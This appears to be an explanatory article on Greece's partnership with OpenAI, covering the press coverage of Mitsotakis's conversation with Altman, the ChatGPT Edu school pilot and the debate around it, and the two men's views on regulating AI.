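| Davies (Euronews) | The deal for schools and start-ups | No | Cheating, false information, the lawsuit |
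| To Vima | The conversation | Yes | Mitsotakis's concerns about children and democracy |
| iefimerida | AI as an opportunity for Greece | Yes | None |
| Newsbomb | The memorandum | Yes | None |
| Carassava (iefimerida) | The school pilot | Yes | None |
| Pagenews | Greece's progress through technology | Yes | Mitsotakis's concerns about children and democracy |

Reuters and Euronews covered the story as a contract between a government and a technology company, and neither mentioned that the prime minister had talked to Altman. The Greek outlets mostly treated the conversation as an occasion for Mitsotakis to explain his policies. Of the seven reports, only Pagenews quoted Altman directly. Only Davies included criticisms that had not come from Mitsotakis, and her article did not mention the conversation. The Greek reports conveyed the prime minister's concern for children's mental health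 but did not mention that the company was in court over a child's death.

None of the seven asked whether a head of government should share a platform with a company that was about to supply his country's schools. It is not improper for a prime minister to appear with a supplier to mark an agreement, and governments often do it. But the arrangement made hard questions unlikely, because the moderator, Zacharaki, was responsible for the school programme and, by most accounts, had signed the deal herself. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital-rights group, did object to the signing, but because of how the schools would use the tool.

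The same evening, journalists at a Thessaloniki hotel asked Mitsotakis about Alexis Tsipras, the left-wing former prime minister, who had just spoken at a conference organised by the *Economist*. Mitsotakis replied that he himself had been at an event on AI with the head of OpenAI, and that the journalists could judge for themselves "who represents the past and who represents the future". Protothema based its headline on the remark.

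The school programme itself attracted less interest. Fotopoulou writes in *Who gets to build the AI-powered classroom?* that news of the rollout received only limited attention in the Greek media, where political and economic scandals and the killings of women dominated coverage at the time.

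## What followed in schools and in AI policy

By July 2026, more than 2,000 pupils and about 400 teachers were taking part in the ChatGPT pilot, according to OpenAI. There is no known evaluation of what the pupils learned, and no known decision to extend the programme beyond the original 20 schools. Mitsotakis and Altman had met again in New Delhi in February. That September, Mitsotakis called for binding international rules on AI, though he has said little about what they should contain.

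### The pilot year

The partners planned to start with teachers and bring in pupils later. Migliorisi set out the timetable in *Greece, ChatGPT enters schools*, published in the Italian newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*. Teachers would train in October and November 2025, then use the chatbot until February to prepare lessons, tests and exercises at different levels of difficulty. Between March and June 2026 they would learn how to guide pupils in using it, starting with older pupils. Teachers and pupils would use it in 2026–27, but only in schools that had successfully completed the earlier stages.

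Greek Reporter's *Greece Launches “AI in Schools” Program to Bring ChatGPT Edu Into Classrooms* (2025) likewise said that teachers would start in December and pupils in March. Parapolitika, a Greek news outlet, specified the 10th and 11th grades, the first two years of upper-secondary school. That excludes pupils in the final year, who sit the Panhellenic exams, although Mitsotakis had promoted AI as a way to help pupils prepare for them.

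Parapolitika also counted 14 model and experimental schools among the 20. Together with the six Onassis schools, these account for all 20, so the pilot apparently includes no ordinary state schools. OpenAI appears to have kept the regional part of its promise of a diverse selection, since the schools are in 10 of Greece's 13 regions.

The latest figures come from Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, who spoke at a conference in July 2026. His totals, as Politis reported them, work out at roughly 20 teachers and 100 pupils per school. Pupils therefore almost certainly gained access, but fewer than planned, since Migliorisi had put the first batch of pupil licences at around 5,000. The gap may reflect caution, because the plan was to activate licences gradually, once teachers were ready to supervise.

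Duff Gordon added that early data showed high rates of acceptance and use, but Politis gives no numbers for either. In November 2026, OpenAI published a report on its education partnerships in his region, which it introduced in *Closing the AI guidance gap in education*. According to a Korean summary, *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), OpenAI does not count account activations, usage or satisfaction as evidence of learning, and it advises governments to arrange independent evaluations that a supplier cannot refuse. The summary also says the report contains no measured learning outcomes, and therefore none from Greece.

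Estonia is further ahead. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was working with the University of Tartu and Stanford to study how AI affects more than 20,000 Estonian pupils, and promised to publish the findings. It listed Greece in the same group of partner countries and said that deployments there begin as research partnerships, but it described no study in Greek schools. The only Greek result it gave was about start-ups.

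The Estonian surveys also show that teachers' approval is a poor guide to pupils' experience. Of 828 teachers who responded, 794 used AI in their work, and 723 of them estimated that it saved them an average of 1.8 hours a week, according to the Korean summary. Satisfaction with a learning app for pupils in the same national programme was only 3.07 out of 5 among 182 respondents.

The Tipping Point, which oversees teacher training in the Greek pilot, has trained far more teachers through a separate course on AI in the classroom, which it ran with the state's Institute of Educational Policy and the support of Piraeus Bank. Skai, a Greek broadcaster, reported in July 2026 that 1,044 teachers had completed the course. These teachers are not users of ChatGPT Edu in the pilot.

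### Objections and replies

Some secondary-school teachers feared that the chatbot would gradually sideline them and even eventually lead to classrooms without teachers. Migliorisi attributes this fear to members of OLME, a federation representing some 85,000 teachers, and draws partly on interviews in the *Guardian*. The ministry replied that the tool would accompany ordinary lessons and that teachers could choose whether to take part. In AMNA's *ChatGPT Edu arriving in Greek schools within 2026*, Zacharaki described AI "as an ally of education and not as a substitute for it". Letting teachers opt out is a better answer to their fear than this assurance, because they can act on it. Migliorisi mentions no such choice for pupils.

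Teachers also asked why AI should come before heating. Migliorisi describes schools where the radiators run for an hour a day in winter and the electrical sockets are not always adequate. Some teachers wanted the government to deal with buildings, salaries and class sizes first. An academic commentary published by Manchester Metropolitan University calls teacher training and digital infrastructure in Greece "embryonic". The ministry is not known to have replied on this point. Since the Onassis Foundation pays for the pilot, cancelling it would not by itself free public money for heating. A national programme, however, would need funding for hundreds of thousands of licences, and schools would need reliable equipment.

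Homo Digitalis wrote to the ministry and parliament in September 2025 to ask why Greece had picked an American company with what the group called a history of violating the GDPR, instead of turning to Greek universities, public research centres or open-source software. The group told a podcast that it had received no answer, according to Karagiorgos's *ChatGPT lands in Greek classrooms*. Karagiorgos adds that the government did not consult teachers or digital-rights groups beforehand and chose the schools without transparent criteria.

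The government has since signed agreements with other AI companies. It signed one with Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, in November 2025, according to the Greek Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ conversation with Arthur Mensch* (2025). These agreements make the state as a whole less dependent on OpenAI, but they do little to reduce that dependence in the pilot schools, where teachers are building lesson plans and custom GPTs on OpenAI's product. As teachers build more of these, they would lose more work by switching to another company.

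The ministry and its partners responded more fully to concerns about pupils' data. They said that ChatGPT Edu runs in a closed environment, that OpenAI does not train its models on school data, and that the contracts forbid the company to sell or share it. The ministry also involved its data protection officer and began a data protection impact assessment, which EU law requires for risky uses of personal data. These terms would resolve the most obvious privacy concerns if the partners keep to them, but outsiders would need to see the assessment and the contracts to check. The terms do not resolve Homo Digitalis's broader complaint about relying on a foreign company's closed system.

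The hardest objection, which some pupils and teachers raised with journalists, is that algorithms would end up doing the thinking. Karagiorgos uses the term "cognitive debt" for the habit of letting convenience replace thought. Migliorisi reports that Altman answered by calling ChatGPT "a calculator for words". People once feared that calculators would end mathematics teaching, he argued, but pupils went on to harder problems. The comparison only partly holds, because a calculator does one step of a problem that the pupil still has to set up, whereas a chatbot can write the whole essay. Duff Gordon was more careful in July, when he said that AI should not become a machine for ready-made answers and that pupils should learn when to distrust it.

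Research so far suggests that both sides could be right, depending on how pupils use the tool. *Friend or foe?* (2026), a publication by the European Commission's Directorate-General for Education, Youth, Sport and Culture, summarises experiments in which pupils who engaged constructively with generative AI learned more, while those who mechanically copied its output could learn less. In the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds, pupils who used chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science on average. Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's education director, cautioned that this does not show that chatbots caused the lower scores. Weaker pupils may ask for help more often.

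Guidance is the obvious remedy, but many pupils don't get it. OpenAI's November report cited a survey of 5,000 pupils aged 13 to 19 in ten European countries, in which 79% had used AI for homework but only 47% had received guidance on how to use it. This supports the Greek decision to train teachers first, but it doesn't favour ChatGPT Edu in particular, because a school could teach the same habits with another product.

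### The start-up accelerator

The Greek AI Accelerator chose 21 start-ups from 240 applications, according to OpenAI. Mitsotakis took part in a discussion of the programme at the Athens Conservatory on 4 February 2026, Proto Thema reported in *Kyriakos Mitsotakis* (2026).

OpenAI wrote that the programme would "keep talent building at home", but it gave no figures on jobs, investment or founders who had stayed in Greece. The number of applications shows demand for free credits and mentoring. The partners promised an impact report, which could address whether the companies do better than they would have without the programme, but no such report has appeared.

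### New Delhi and San Francisco

Mitsotakis and Altman met in person on the sidelines of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. To Vima (2026) reported that Mitsotakis also addressed the summit and outlined his government's approach to AI. The meeting with Altman was private, unlike the Thessaloniki conversation, and no transcript is known.

Protothema reports that they reviewed the school programme and considered extending their cooperation to other fields, but it does not name the fields or report any agreement. Pupils were not due to start until the following month, so the review can have covered little more than the teachers' first experiences.

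Mitsotakis held separate meetings in New Delhi with the heads of Mistral and the synthetic-voice company ElevenLabs, and with Brad Smith of Microsoft. Protothema describes the talks together, reporting that they covered the state portal gov.gr, access for elderly and disabled people, and uses of AI in health, education and justice. It also reports that Mitsotakis stressed children's mental health and the integrity of elections. He may well have raised both with Altman, but the article does not say that he did.

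The ElevenLabs talks led to a memorandum in May to let people speak to gov.gr instead of typing. No comparable new agreement with OpenAI is known.

In September 2026 Mitsotakis visited San Francisco, OpenAI's home city. At an Endeavor Greece event there called "The Future of AI Elsewhere", he talked with four founders of Greek origin, from Arena, Runway, Tunic Pay and Resolve AI, and asked them about moving part of their work to Greece, according to the Greek news site Enikos. Stavropoulos moderated. Altman was not among the speakers Enikos named, and there is no evidence that he and Mitsotakis met privately during the trip.

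### Mitsotakis on oversight

Less than two weeks after his conversation with Hassabis, Mitsotakis spoke about AI at the UN Security Council, of which Greece was then an elected member. His speech, which the Permanent Mission of Greece to the United Nations published as *Security Council High-Level Open Debate* (2025), concerned AI in war and international security. He recalled that earlier generations had built institutions to govern nuclear energy and arms control, and wanted "mechanisms" to do the same for AI. He said the Council must "now rise to govern the age of AI".

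Mitsotakis did not say what the mechanisms would be, which systems they would restrict, who would carry out inspections or what the penalties would be. OpenAI had made a similar nuclear comparison in 2023, but had also suggested specific powers. Mitsotakis also argued that Greece and its partners must invest in military AI themselves, under international law and human oversight, because "malign actors" were racing ahead. The Council is unlikely to regulate AI, because the United States, China and Russia can each veto any decision with legal force and two of them are competing over the technology.

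In May 2026, at the Panathēnea technology festival in Athens, Mitsotakis warned more specifically about AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or partners), especially those that talk. He said they could give children and teenagers the illusion of a relationship that replaces a human one. "This for me is simply not acceptable," he said, according to *Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis’ remarks during his conversation* (Greek Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

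Mitsotakis was sharing the stage with the head of ElevenLabs, and had just praised the idea of a state voice agent that would notice when an elderly woman was angry about her pension and try to calm her. So he objected to companies offering children software as a companion, not to all software that responds to emotion. He cited the OpenAI school programme as the good side of AI in education, because pupils would use it in "a regulated environment".

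Mitsotakis said that rules on companions should come after rules on social media. He did not say whether he wanted an age limit, a design standard or an outright ban, or whether Greece or the EU should enforce it. One possible model is Greece's plan to bar children under 15 from the large social media platforms from early 2027. In July 2026, he told Hemant Taneja that a legal ban would help parents who were losing to the argument that "all the other kids have it". He also wanted a European framework to help implement the ban, and complained that von der Leyen's proposals fell short. A similar age limit for chatbots would not affect most of the pupils in the ChatGPT pilot, because they are 15 or older.

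Mitsotakis was gloomier about AI in the July conversation, which he published on his website as Prime Minister, than in any earlier one. He said that the chance of something going badly wrong was "too big to ignore", but doubted that the United States was inclined to slow down, given its race with China. He said that some technology leaders, whom he did not name, were "obsessed" with being a week or a month ahead of their rivals. He also thought that the largest companies had become difficult to contain, and recalled that the state had broken up firms that were too powerful in the late 19th century. Asked to choose between "hopeful" and "worried" for the next ten years, he chose "worried".

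Two months later, after visiting New York and San Francisco, Mitsotakis nevertheless called for binding international regulation of AI in his weekly review of 27 September, according to *Mitsotakis Calls for Global AI Regulation* (Carassava, 2026). News 24/7 put his demand for regulation in its headline. Neither outlet's summary specifies which systems the rules would cover or who would enforce them.

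His foreign minister, Giorgos Gerapetritis, was more specific at the UN that same week. Lykavitos reported that he wanted an international framework with rules on licensing, supervision and penalties, and an international body to follow the technology's development. He called it an illusion to think that AI companies could regulate themselves. Capital.gr describes the proposed body as supervisory, which would make it stronger than one that only monitors. Although these are Gerapetritis's words, a foreign minister at the UN normally speaks for his government, so they are the best available guide to what "binding" might mean.

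At home, the government has had to apply existing rules, and in July 2026 it brought a bill to parliament to implement the EU AI Act. The State General Accounting Office describes the bill's purpose as creating a framework for supervising AI systems. The bill had 49 articles by the time it left committee, according to the Hellenic Parliament's *Έκθεση επί του νομοσχεδίου «Μέτρα εφαρμογής του Κανονισμού (ΕΕ) 2024/1689»*. Unlike the proposals at the UN, this kind of oversight is legally binding, but it applies only to the EU market.

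### Altman on government scrutiny

Altman gave his own view of government scrutiny in September 2026, at a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina. OpenAI was about to release Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cyber capability. The Trump administration had already reviewed Astra under a voluntary scheme that can give officials access for up to 30 days. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* reports that he called the review a "productive process" and said that close work with the safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would matter more as models became more capable.

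Altman also said he had expected Congress to create a "basic framework" for advanced AI after his 2023 testimony, but it had not. He attributed this to the speed of the technology, the difficulty of regulating the right things without slowing innovation, and how hard it is to get Congress to do anything large. He criticised both "doomerism" in the service of power and optimism that ignores the risks.

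Altman and Mitsotakis agree that governments should be involved with the most capable systems, and neither expects much from Washington soon. Altman attributed the delay to slow legislators and fast technology, while Mitsotakis attributed it to a race in which neither companies nor governments want to stop. Mitsotakis's explanation gives a stronger reason for binding rules, because a company that fears losing a race has an incentive to leave any voluntary arrangement that slows it down.

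Mitsotakis and Altman differ mainly on whether rules should be compulsory. Mitsotakis wants binding international rules, while the review Altman praised is national and voluntary. The White House does not plan to publish the review's terms, so outsiders cannot tell what would count as failing it. Altman's praise does not mean he opposes a compulsory review, and his disappointment with Congress suggests that he still wants some legislation. Even so, the licences and penalties Gerapetritis proposed are closer to what Altman asked the Senate for in 2023 than to the arrangement Altman defended in 2026.

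Altman and Mitsotakis also worry about different things. Altman's remarks to Axios concerned the capabilities of new models and how officials should examine them before release. Mitsotakis has been most specific about products children already use. Testing for dangerous cyber capabilities would do little to address that concern, because a chatbot could pass every such test and still be the kind of companion he called unacceptable.
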